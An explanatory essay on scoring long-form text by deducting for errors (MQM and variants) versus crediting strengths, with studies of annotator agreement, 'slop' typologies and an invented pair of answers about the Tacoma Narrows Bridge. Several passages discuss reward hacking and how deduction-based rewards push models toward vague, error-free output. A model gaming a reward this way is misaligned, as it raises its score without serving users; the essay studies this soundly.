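# Scoring long-form text by deducting errors or by crediting strengths

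## How error-deduction scoring works

In error-deduction scoring, a reader lists the errors in a text, assigns each one points according to how serious it is, and subtracts the total from a fixed maximum. Examiners of translators grade this way, and researchers now use the method on text written by language models, such as translations, summaries and answers several paragraphs long. The main alternative is to give points for what a text does well. Many schemes combine the two, but in deduction-only scoring a text starts at the maximum and can only lose points. Developers use such scores to compare and train models, so the choice of scheme affects what the models write.

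### Marking spans instead of giving a grade

The simplest way to grade a long answer is to ask a reader for one number, but that number doesn't show where the answer lost points. A 400-word answer that scores 4 out of 6 may be accurate for two paragraphs, wrong in one sentence and repetitive at the end. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of the usual method of training on human preferences, in which people pick the better of two outputs. It adds that people struggle to compare two texts reliably when each has its own mixture of faults.

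Evaluators usually locate errors with span annotation, which marks the stretch of text each judgement applies to. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines each annotation as a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason. Anyone who wants to dispute the judgement or repair the text can then find the exact passage.

### The MQM procedure

The standard example of error-deduction scoring is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations that came out of a European Union research project and first appeared in 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) divides MQM into an error typology, which is a fixed list of categories that annotators use to label errors, and a scoring model, which turns those labels into a number. The typology has seven top-level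 dimensions, such as accuracy, with narrower types like omission and mistranslation beneath them. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary hosted by W3C, defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation", so the concept extends beyond translation.

MQM is really a kit from which each user assembles a version. The version that most researchers use comes from Google. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators judge English–German and Chinese–English translations of news, some by machines and some by people. An annotator worked through a document one segment at a time, a segment being one or more sentences, with the source text alongside. The procedure for each fault went like this:

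1. Highlight the span, as narrowly as possible. Two mistranslated words in one sentence make two errors.
2. Choose a category, such as Accuracy/Omission, Fluency/Grammar or Style/Awkward.
3. Choose a severity: major for a real error of translation or grammar, minor for a smaller imperfection, neutral for a matter of taste.
4. Add the penalty for that error to the segment's total.

Annotators marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the five worst if there were more. If a segment was too garbled to tell its errors apart, they marked the whole segment as a single "non-translation" error.

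The penalty depends on the severity weight, the number of points an error costs. Freitag and colleagues settled on these:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The team chose weights that would keep the ranking of translation systems stable. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights up to 10, and for each combination ranked the systems again on 10,000 resampled test sets. With 5, 1 and 0.1, the full ranking was unchanged in 39% of the German resamples and 28% of the Chinese ones, the best result for the two language pairs together. The ranking also matched the one that other professional translators produced on a plain 0-to-6 scale. The 25 equals five major errors, the most a segment can have, and sets the bottom of the scale. The weight of 5 is therefore a convention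 that keeps rankings of news translations fairly steady, not a measurement of how much more harmful a major error is than a minor one. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, still call this the standard MQM formula.

### The formula and its variants

Written out, with $s_i$ for the severity weight of error $i$, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \text{maximum} - \sum_i s_i$$

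Freitag and colleagues report the sum of the deductions, so 0 is a perfect segment and 25 the worst possible. Others subtract the sum from 100. In *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015) score a text of about 100 words with two minor errors and three major ones. They deduct 1 point for a minor error and only 2 for a major one, so the text loses 2 + 6 = 8 points and scores 92. Under the Google weights, it would lose 2 + 15 = 17 points and score 83.

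Longer texts collect more errors, so many versions divide the penalties by the number of words. *LQM* (2026), a translation scheme that sorts errors by linguistic level, uses

$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{P}{L}$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties and $L$ the length in words. A result below 0 counts as 0. The weights are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Lommel and colleagues give the same three weights as MQM's defaults. A critical error, in their definition, makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. They leave a good deal to the customer. A buyer of translated contracts can make accuracy errors cost more than style errors, and can set the pass mark at 99.5 where a buyer of technical help pages might accept 97.2.

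Mariana and colleagues add back points for fluency errors already in the source text, but none of these variants awards points for a translation's strengths.

### From translation to other text

The procedure needs a reader and a list of error categories, but it doesn't need a source text. Researchers soon applied it to other kinds of writing. *Not All Errors are Equal* (2022) argues that errors of accuracy and fluency are general enough to extend to new domains, so it bases its automatic metric for generated text on MQM, with the same penalties of 5 and 1. In *TIGERScore* (2023), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained a language model to list the errors in summaries, long-form answers, replies to instructions and several other kinds of text. Each error has a location, an explanation and a penalty between 0.5 and 5. The penalties are subtracted from 0, the best possible score, which "means perfect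 generation". Kasner and colleagues had crowdworkers and language models mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from tables of data.

### The case for an error list

Error-deduction scoring is attractive in practice because each deduction is tied to a specific error that a second person can check, unlike a bare score of 83. If an annotator reports a mistranslation in the third sentence, anyone who knows both languages can read that sentence and decide whether they agree.

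Freitag and colleagues go further, arguing that any score or ranking of translations already rests on the errors and imperfections the rater noticed, whether or not the rater wrote them down. Asking for one number forces the rater to weigh all of these at once, perhaps in a hurry or with weights that don't suit the task. With a written list, the weighing can come later. They conclude that an "explicit error listing contains all necessary information for judging translation quality", and call such a list a "platinum standard" against which to test simpler methods.

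Their data give this some support. For English–German, the agreement rate between pairs of raters was 0.584 with error lists and 0.304 when professionals gave plain ratings. For Chinese–English, the rates were 0.412 and 0.169. With error lists, all three human translations into German also scored better than the best machine system, averaging between 0.75 and 1.41 penalty points per segment against its 2.02. Earlier ratings, which the annual Conference on Machine Translation had collected without error lists, had put one of those three human translations last of ten.

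The argument, however, is about translation, where it is most plausible. The source text determines what a translation should contain, so one translation can hardly be better than another except by falling short of the original less often. The argument is less plausible for answers to open questions, which have no source text to compare them with.

The method is also expensive, costing about three times as much as plain ratings in the Google study, and annotators often disagree about where the errors are. Almaghout and colleagues compared independent rounds of human annotation of the same translations using F1, which runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The F1 for error spans marked in different rounds was only 0.51, even though spans counted as matching if they shared a single character. The F1 for which segments had no errors was 0.10. The segments were mostly long, and in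 a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs, one professional will see a minor flaw where another sees none. Lommel and colleagues regard such disagreement as a property of language rather than a failing of the annotators, and say that trained linguists converge on larger samples. That may be right, but a finding of "no errors" in one short text is still less reliable than a perfect score suggests.

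### An example: two answers about a bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the US state of Washington fell into Puget Sound about four months after it opened in 1940. Suppose that someone asks two language models, "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" Both answers here are invented. This is Answer A:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge. It collapsed in 1940. Wind caused the collapse. The deck moved a great deal before it fell. Engineers learned from the disaster.

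And this is Answer B:

> The bridge opened in June 1940 and fell on November 7. Its main span ran 2,800 feet between the towers. The deck was very narrow for that length, and it had little stiffness against twisting. In a wind of about 80 miles an hour the deck began to twist from side to side. Each twist changed how the wind pushed on the deck, and the changed push made the next twist larger. Suspender cables snapped, and the middle of the main span dropped into the strait. Designers of later long bridges therefore test scale models in a wind tunnel first.

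Answer A makes five general statements, all true. Answer B explains the mechanism, gives figures and draws a lesson for later bridges, but it has two errors. It gives the wind speed as 80 miles an hour, when it was about 40. A reader who believes this will picture a storm overpowering the bridge and miss the striking fact that a fairly ordinary wind destroyed it, so the error is major and the scorer deducts 5 points. Answer B also says the bridge opened in June, when it opened on July 1. The explanation doesn't depend on the month, so this error is minor and the scorer deducts 1 point.

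A therefore loses no points and scores the maximum of 100, while B loses 6 and scores 94. Adjusting for length doesn't change B's score, because B has exactly 100 words. A ranks above B and ties with every other answer in which nobody marks an error. Most people who wanted to know why the bridge fell would probably still prefer B, even though it gets the wind speed wrong.

### Credits, claims and rewards

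A scheme can put B ahead only if it counts what B contains. A credit is points given for something good in a text, such as explaining how the twisting grew. Credits often come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sort the criteria into two classes. Presence criteria require a text to contain something wanted, such as "explains that the deck twisted", and absence criteria require it to avoid something unwanted, such as "gives a false wind speed". Answer B meets the criterion about twisting and fails the one about wind speed, and Answer A does the reverse.

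Another approach is to count claims. A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer text. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls this an "atomic fact" and notes that one sentence may contain several. Factual precision, as defined in *FActScore* (2023), is the share of a text's claims that evidence supports, with every claim counting equally. The detail level is the number of supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, prefer it to length because a model can make an answer longer by adding false statements. Answer A has five claims, all supported, so its factual precision is 100% and its detail level is 5. Answer B has twelve on a reasonable count, ten of them supported, so its precision is 83% and its detail level is 10.

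Any of these numbers can serve as a reward, which is the number that training teaches a model to maximize. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers meant it to measure. Much recent work uses group-relative training, a kind of reinforcement learning whose best-known algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely. If the group contains only A and B and the reward is the deduction score, A scores 3 points above the average of 97 and B scores 3 points below it, so training makes A more likely.

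## Why a flawless but dull text reaches the top score

Suppose the writer of Answer B corrects its two mistakes. The scorer now has nothing to deduct, so B scores 100, the same as Answer A. No further improvement can raise B's score above A's.

### The ceiling in the formula

Changing the severity weights can't lower the dull text's score, because a text with no errors loses no points whether a major error deducts 5 points or 500. The two answers can get different scores only if the scheme adds dullness to its error typology or gives some form of credit for strengths.

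Researchers compare translation systems by averaging each system's penalties over hundreds of segments, so ties between single texts matter less. Two systems can tie on most segments and still differ on the rest. But as systems improve, the ranking depends on fewer segments.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reanalysed the MQM annotations that the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collected from 2022 to 2024. WMT's annotators also mark errors in the human translations, without treating them as a gold standard. These are the 2024 results, with average penalties per segment:

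| Language pair | Human segments with no marked error | Human penalty | Best system's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (two human translations) | 58% and 52% | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 68% | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| English–Spanish | 81% | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The best system beat the human translation in all three language pairs. For English–Spanish, that was GPT-4, with a nearly perfect average penalty of 0.12 points per segment. Any error worse than a minor punctuation slip adds at least 1 point, so at most 12% of GPT-4's segments can contain one. If two systems both did that well, they would tie on at least 76% of segments, ignoring minor punctuation errors, and their ranking would depend on the remaining 24% at most.

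### When noise decides the ranking

GPT-4's English–Spanish score covers about 620 segments, so its penalties add up to roughly 75 points, equivalent to fifteen major errors. An annotator who overlooked three of those errors would improve the system's score by a fifth.

Annotators overlook errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review their own annotations of news translations. The translators deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked but added 41% more for English–German and 30% more for Chinese–English. Differences between teams of annotators can be far larger. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) hired experienced MQM annotators to repeat part of WMT's 2023 English–German evaluation. The new team marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original team had marked 3.37. The number of segments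 that reach the top score therefore depends a good deal on who marks the errors, and Kim and colleagues say the same about the differences between their language pairs. Riley and colleagues warn that as translation systems improve, this variation in annotation may outweigh the real differences between them.

Better annotation can break some of the ties. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song et al., 2025), annotators who marked errors in two translations side by side found many Chinese–English accuracy errors that ordinary MQM had left unmarked. A second annotation pass also helps. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, the rate at which separate raters agreed on the better of two translations rose from about 0.57 to 0.65 once both sides had been re-annotated.

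Another remedy is to choose harder texts. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, trained a model to predict from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, so that test designers can pick passages on which even good systems make mistakes. The predictions are rough: their rank correlation with the actual scores was 0.182, although the best possible result without knowing the target language was only 0.224. The method did better than choosing by length (0.121) or asking GPT-4o (0.080).

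These remedies all work by finding or provoking more errors, so they suit translation better than open-ended writing. A closer reading of Answer A would turn up no mistakes. A harder question about the bridge might not produce any either, since a writer can say something vague and true about almost any subject.

### GenericBot and the second question

Google researchers dealt with the same problem in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), where they introduced a chatbot called Meena and needed a way to compare it with others. Their raters first decided whether each reply made sense. This is an absence criterion, because raters had to answer no if anything seemed off, whether the reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or false.

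To show what that question rewards on its own, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They ran it on 1,477 short conversations and had five crowdworkers judge each reply. GenericBot's replies made sense more often than those of DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that could hold a conversation.

To solve this, the team also asked raters whether each reply that made sense was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks, but a reply about Roger Federer is. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

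| Chatbot | Makes sense | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

The researchers used GenericBot to demonstrate a problem they already knew about, which was that earlier systems had learned to avoid errors by giving vague replies. Partly for that reason, they had settled on both questions in pilot studies before they tested any chatbot.

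Raters agreed less often on the second question, whether a reply was specific (66% of the time), than on whether it made sense (76%). Even so, the combined score correlated closely with how often crowdworkers called a chatbot's replies human-like (R² = 0.96 across the chatbots and a human baseline).

Two years later, *LaMDA* (2022), which describes another Google dialogue model, added a third yes-or-no label, "interestingness", to separate replies that are only sensible and specific from better ones. It gives the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. Telling them to pick the ball up and then throw it makes sense and is specific to the question, but it is useless. A better reply describes holding the ball in both hands, swinging the arm and extending the elbow before letting go. The label was for replies that would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or that were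 unexpected, witty or insightful. Raters could give it only to replies they had already marked as sensible and specific, so a witty reply that made no sense got no credit.

Yes-or-no credits therefore also have a ceiling. Asking whether replies were specific separated DialoGPT from GenericBot, but that question stops separating models once most of their replies are specific. Each new label raises the maximum score by one step, but a better model can reach that maximum too.

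### Literary translation

Readers of literature care about style as well as accuracy. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) took 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary works in English and German. They gathered published human translations into English, German or Chinese, along with the output of nine machine systems, and checked how often each evaluation method ranked the human translation higher.

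Four students, one for each language pair, evaluated the translations in three ways. They marked errors under MQM with the usual weights, and they rated each translation from 0 to 6, paying particular attention to style and artistry. For a sample of paragraphs, they picked the best and worst of four or five translations without knowing who or what had produced them. Professional translators also gave 0-to-6 ratings on a sample. The strongest systems were GPT-4o, DeepL, Google Translate and Qwen.

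| Method | Human ahead of the strongest systems | Human ahead of the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, students | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| 0-to-6 rating, students | 42.5% | 87.3% |
| Best–worst choice, students | 82.1% | not tested |
| 0-to-6 rating, professionals | 94.4% | not tested |

MQM distinguished human translations well from those of the weaker systems, which made many errors. With the strongest systems, it scored the human translation no higher than the machine's in more than half of the paragraphs. Annotators marked no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, but Zhang and colleagues found that these were still worse than the human versions in wording or overall style.

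Counting errors isn't the whole explanation, however. The students' 0-to-6 ratings did no better than their MQM scores, even though the ratings involve no deductions. Best–worst choice also has an advantage because it doesn't allow ties. The professionals might have done as well with MQM as with ratings, but they didn't use it. The gap between MQM and best–worst choice also varied between languages. For German–Chinese, MQM put the human translation ahead in 30% of paragraphs and best–worst choice in 95%, but for German–English the figures were 60% and 67%. Most language pairs had only one student, so individual habits could explain part of that variation. Averaged over all paragraphs, MQM scores still ranked the human translators first, 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4o.

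The same students used all three methods, which seems to me hard to explain away. Their best–worst choices show that they could usually tell the human translation was better, but their error lists usually didn't reflect this.

The professionals had a different objection to counting errors. A literary translator sometimes leaves something out or shifts a meaning on purpose, because the sentence works better that way in the new language. An annotator comparing the translation with the source may mark the change as an omission or a mistranslation. A deduction-only score then penalizes the translator for a skilled choice.

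Automatic error-counting did much worse than the students. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list MQM errors, ranked the human translation above the strongest systems in only 5.4% of paragraphs. A prompt adapted to literature raised that to 9.6%. The method mostly tracked accuracy and was less reliable on style, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models also favour text like their own. Ordinary readers seem to agree with the professionals, since *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that they still prefer human translations.

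### Pairs without errors

Removing the errors from texts is a more direct way to test what judges notice. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The genres include fiction, poetry, advertising and functional documents such as meeting minutes.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means technically correct but formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative and good enough to publish. A pair went into the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The typical English pair matches a text scored 3 with one scored 2, so the benchmark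 tests whether a judge can tell good writing from writing that merely has nothing wrong with it.

A reward model is trained to predict which text people will prefer, and developers use its output as the reward when they train other models. In tests by Ying and colleagues, four standard reward models, which output a single number, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models, acting as judges, averaged 53.9%. By contrast, reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and following instructions. The researchers conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors.

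They also report a much better result, 81.8%, for one reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, but only in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this kind scored between 50% and 63%. Among the general-purpose judges, those that reason at length did no better than the others, so reasoning does not reliably help.

The near-chance averages also have problems. One of the four standard reward models, AceMath, was built for mathematics, so nobody should expect it to judge poetry well. The published results also list identical English scores for AceMath and another, much larger model in every genre, which looks like a copying error. Excluding both models' English scores raises the average only to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

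The texts were also only loosely matched for length. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. Favouring longer texts would probably have raised a judge's score somewhat, which makes the low scores more surprising. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and today's models may do better.

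The experiment suggests that replacing an error list with a learned overall score may not remove the ceiling. If a reward model has mostly learned to detect errors, it will have little basis for choosing between Answer A and the corrected Answer B, even though its design allows it to score B higher. The experiment doesn't test MQM, because none of these judges uses a deduction formula.

### Where a tie is the right result

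For some texts, having no errors is enough. A label on a medicine bottle should give the right dose in clear words, with nothing missing. Two labels that both do this should get the same score, and a scorer who rewarded one of them for originality would be making a mistake. The same is true of much routine writing, such as parking notices and software error messages, which readers only want to be correct and quick to read.

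Error marking began as a way to find faults. Kocmi and colleagues describe MQM as an error-diagnostics protocol that researchers later repurposed for scoring. If the list of errors is empty, an editor has nothing to repair. The maximum score becomes a problem only when someone uses the same list to decide which of two error-free texts is better.

Freitag and colleagues could add that ordinary rating scales have ceilings too. The 0-to-6 scale they compared with MQM defines its top grade as "Perfect Meaning and Grammar", so it can't rank one translation above another if both meet that description. I think this is a good defence of MQM for scoring news translations, but a weaker one for scoring explanations, essays and stories, where texts with perfect grammar and no false statements can differ enormously in quality.

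### Adding an overall rating

Kocmi and colleagues propose Error Span Annotation (ESA), which keeps the error marking and adds a rating. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without choosing a category. Then, with the highlights still visible, they rate the whole segment from 0 to 100 on a slider. That rating is the score, so no formula has to convert errors into points.

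The rating lets annotators distinguish between texts that have no marked errors. One practice example in the ESA tutorial is a translation that contains no particular mistake but doesn't sound natural. The tutorial tells annotators to highlight nothing and set the slider to about 70. Under MQM, the same translation with no errors marked would get a perfect score.

Overall ratings produce fewer ties at the top. In WMT's 2023 English–German data, 30.8% of the MQM annotations contained no errors, while raters who only gave a number from 0 to 100 chose 100 5.2% of the time. Those raters used an older method without highlighting, so ESA's share may differ.

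Kocmi's team tested ESA on 12 machine systems and one human translation. ESA ranked 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's original MQM evaluation, and annotators worked about a third faster than with MQM. Their slider ratings also reflected problems they hadn't highlighted. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators highlighted the damage 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower rating 86% of the time.

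Still, the ratings depend heavily on errors. The researchers found that the error weights that best reproduced the annotators' ratings counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the 5 to 1 ratio that Freitag's team had chosen for other reasons. This is some support for the view that, at least for translations, people who give an overall rating are largely counting errors.

ESA therefore lets an annotator lower a stiff or awkward text to 70, but the label at 100 is only "Perfect meaning and grammar", which the guidelines explain as full consistency with the source. An annotator who applied these instructions to the two answers about the bridge would have no clear reason to lower Answer A's score, because its meaning is accurate and its grammar is fine. WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, gives competent but predictable writing a 2 and keeps the top grade of 3 for writing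 that does more than avoid mistakes.

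## Marking dullness as a fault

The simplest way to lower Answer A's score is to add an error category, such as "too general", that annotators can mark. The new category gets a severity weight, and the formula stays the same. An answer with no false statements can then still lose points.

Marking dullness as a fault stretches the word "error", though perhaps not very far. The MQM glossary's definition of an error covers violations of a rule of good writing, and "be specific" is an old rule. Some typologies already list weaknesses as well as false statements. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorts the failures of AI agents that write research reports. "Lack of analytical depth" accounts for 11.1% of them, slightly more than misunderstanding the request (10.6%).

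### What professional writers edit out

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, built a typology from the changes that writers make to model prose. Eight writers with graduate training in creative writing edited 25 paragraphs each and described every problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four of the writers had raised it:

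- **Cliché:** a phrase or idea that has lost its force through overuse.
- **Unnecessary or redundant exposition:** a statement of what the reader already knows or can infer.
- **Purple prose:** ornate language that conveys little.
- **Poor sentence structure:** run-on sentences and missing transitions.
- **Lack of specificity and detail:** a generalization where the reader needs something concrete.
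- **Awkward word choice and phrasing.**
- **Tense inconsistency.**

Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, written by three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B). They made 8,035 edits and chose "other" for only ten. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%, even though the prompts told the models to avoid clichés. Lack of specificity, purple prose and tense together made up the remaining 17%.

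Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on average, but only by 0.23 when the category also had to match. One writer called "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and another called it unnecessary exposition, and both labels are reasonable. Such a disagreement affects the score only if the scheme deducts more for one category than for the other.

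The writers also rated each paragraph from 1 to 10. After an adjustment for harsh and lenient raters, paragraphs that scored 2 averaged 10.2 edits and those that scored 10 averaged 2.4. Clichés and awkward phrases became rarer as the ratings rose, but edits for lack of specificity stayed roughly constant. So lack of specificity, the category that best fits Answer A, was a poor guide to the overall rating, at least among these paragraphs.

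Fixing the faults improved the text. Twelve of the writers ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing who had edited them, and nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on. They put the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time and the unedited original last 60% of the time. This result is probably the best argument for treating weak prose as a list of faults, but a good editor also adds things, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing what was wrong. The edits later became training data for a reward model.

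### Seven codes for slop

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, language technology and philosophy to define it. They then grouped the answers into seven codes under three themes.

Three professional copy-editors applied the codes. Each read 71 news articles, some by people and some by models, and 41 short answers to search queries. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which let the researchers measure agreement. For each text, the copy-editors first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted and coded spans.

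The table shows two measures of agreement on whether a text had a given fault, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be misleadingly low when a label is very rare or very common, and AC1 corrects for this.

| Theme | Code | What it covers | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 |
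| Information utility | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading statements | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organization | 0.11 | 0.51 |
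| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The copy-editors agreed better on where the problems were, with overlaps of 0.64 to 0.80 between pairs. That calculation overstates their agreement because it counts a passage that both people left unmarked as perfect agreement. They hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11 and AC1 from 0.07 to 0.21.

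The labels still predicted the overall judgments when the researchers pooled the three annotators' responses. Texts with more marked spans were more likely to be judged slop (a correlation of 0.63), and each of the seven codes raised that likelihood. Relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors. In the short answers, which averaged 55 words, false statements and poor structure mattered most. Shaib and colleagues suggest that low density may matter less in texts this short.

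Another problem with using the density code on Answer A is that A is denser than Answer B when measured by claims per word. A makes five claims in 30 words, or one for every six, while B makes one for about every eight. An annotator could still mark A, because the guide also lists generic statements under density, but the code is mainly for padding. So are the codes for exposition, purple prose and wordiness, all of which an editor can fix by cutting. Answer A needs more detail, so "lack of specificity and detail" is the category that fits it best.

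### Rescoring the bridge answers

Suppose the scheme now includes a "too general" fault. One annotator marks three sentences in Answer A: "Wind caused the collapse", "The deck moved a great deal before it fell" and "Engineers learned from the disaster". Another feels the whole answer is too general and marks it once. The uncorrected Answer B still scores 94, with or without an adjustment for length.

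| Marks on Answer A | Points lost | Score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, minor | 1 | 99 | 96.7 |
| Three, minor | 3 | 97 | 90 |
| One, major | 5 | 95 | 83.3 |
| Three, major | 15 | 85 | 50 |

Without the length adjustment, A stays ahead of B if the fault is minor. If the fault is major, B wins when A is marked three times but loses when A is marked once. At 2 points a mark, three marks produce a tie. With the adjustment, B is ahead in every row except the top one, because A is so short that each point deducted lowers its score more.

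The corrected version of B scores 100 and beats A at any weight above zero, so penalizing dullness breaks the tie between a dull text and a good one when neither contains a mistake. The size of the weight matters when dullness is compared with a real error, because someone must then decide how many vague sentences are as bad as one false wind speed. Anyone who penalizes low information density in training faces the same decision.

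Neither typology settles how much each fault should count. Chakrabarty and colleagues give no weights. Shaib and colleagues ask annotators to rate how annoying each span is, from a minor issue to one that requires complete rewriting, and a scheme could turn those ratings into points. But those points could understate factual errors, since a false wind speed can mislead readers without annoying them.

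The same sensitivity appears when a program assigns the penalties. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks by penalizing excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock constructions. It then recalculated the scores with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large came last with 97% of the sets, but Kimi K2.6 came first with only 58%, and no set reproduced the original order of all 18 models. Very sloppy writing seems to stand out under almost any weights, while the order of the other models depends on the weights chosen. Ratings based on website visitors' votes were too noisy to settle which order was right.

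### Faults without a location

An annotator can't highlight a missing detail the way they can a wrong date, because it isn't in the text. In one model-written sentence from Chakrabarty and colleagues' collection, a woman's irritation at a noise turns into a strange calm. The writer who edited it added the thought that the noise meant she wasn't the only one awake. The original sentence had no error to correct. The weakness was that nothing interesting followed it, and an annotator who has to highlight something can only highlight a neighbouring sentence.

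Larger weaknesses are even harder to locate in the text. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, had annotators mark faults in the parts of scientific papers that discuss earlier research. One category, "Lacks Synthesis", covers passages that summarize other people's work without connecting it to the author's own argument. Each sentence in such a passage may be fine, so the researchers describe the marked spans as approximate regions. This is good enough for advising a writer but less satisfactory for a score that counts marks, because annotators can record the same complaint as one mark on a paragraph or as separate marks on each of its sentences.

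A scheme could instead let annotators mark the whole text as a single error, as Google's version of MQM does for translations too garbled to analyse. If a wholly generic answer lost 25 points, as those translations do, Answer A would score 75. But annotators would then be giving an overall verdict, and Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors could barely agree on one.

### Agreement on faults and on excellence

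One argument for marking dullness as a fault is that readers agree on faults more easily than on excellence, since most recognize a cliché but judge originality by taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues' first study gives this some support. All eight writers complained of clichés without having a list to choose from, and seven complained of missing detail.

However, the agreement figures mostly don't support it. The 0.23 overlap for matching categories suggests that writers who agree that clichés are bad may not agree on which phrases are clichés. The AC1 of 0.55 for density also makes the annotators' agreement look stronger than it was. Two of the copy-editors agreed mainly that low density was absent, finding it in only 7% of the shared texts between them, while the third found it in more than 40%.

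For comparison, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experts judged stories and agreed on originality with a kappa of about 0.40, higher than for any of the seven slop codes. The comparison is rough because the texts and tasks were different, but it doesn't suggest that dullness is easier to recognize than originality.

Al Sikaiti and Kochmar's results suggest why faults may seem easier to agree on. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on citation format errors, against 0.43 on "Lacks Synthesis" and 0.33 on unclear connections between the works discussed. These figures come from only ten shared documents, and a looser measure of whether spans overlapped gave a different order, with unclear connections highest. Still, people who find faults easier to agree on may be thinking of ones that break a written rule, such as a missing bracket.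 A failure to synthesize breaks no such rule, and neither does being "too general".

Whether a plain sentence is a fault also depends on what the text is for. The bias code covers a missing point of view, which is a serious weakness in a film review but fine in a weather report.

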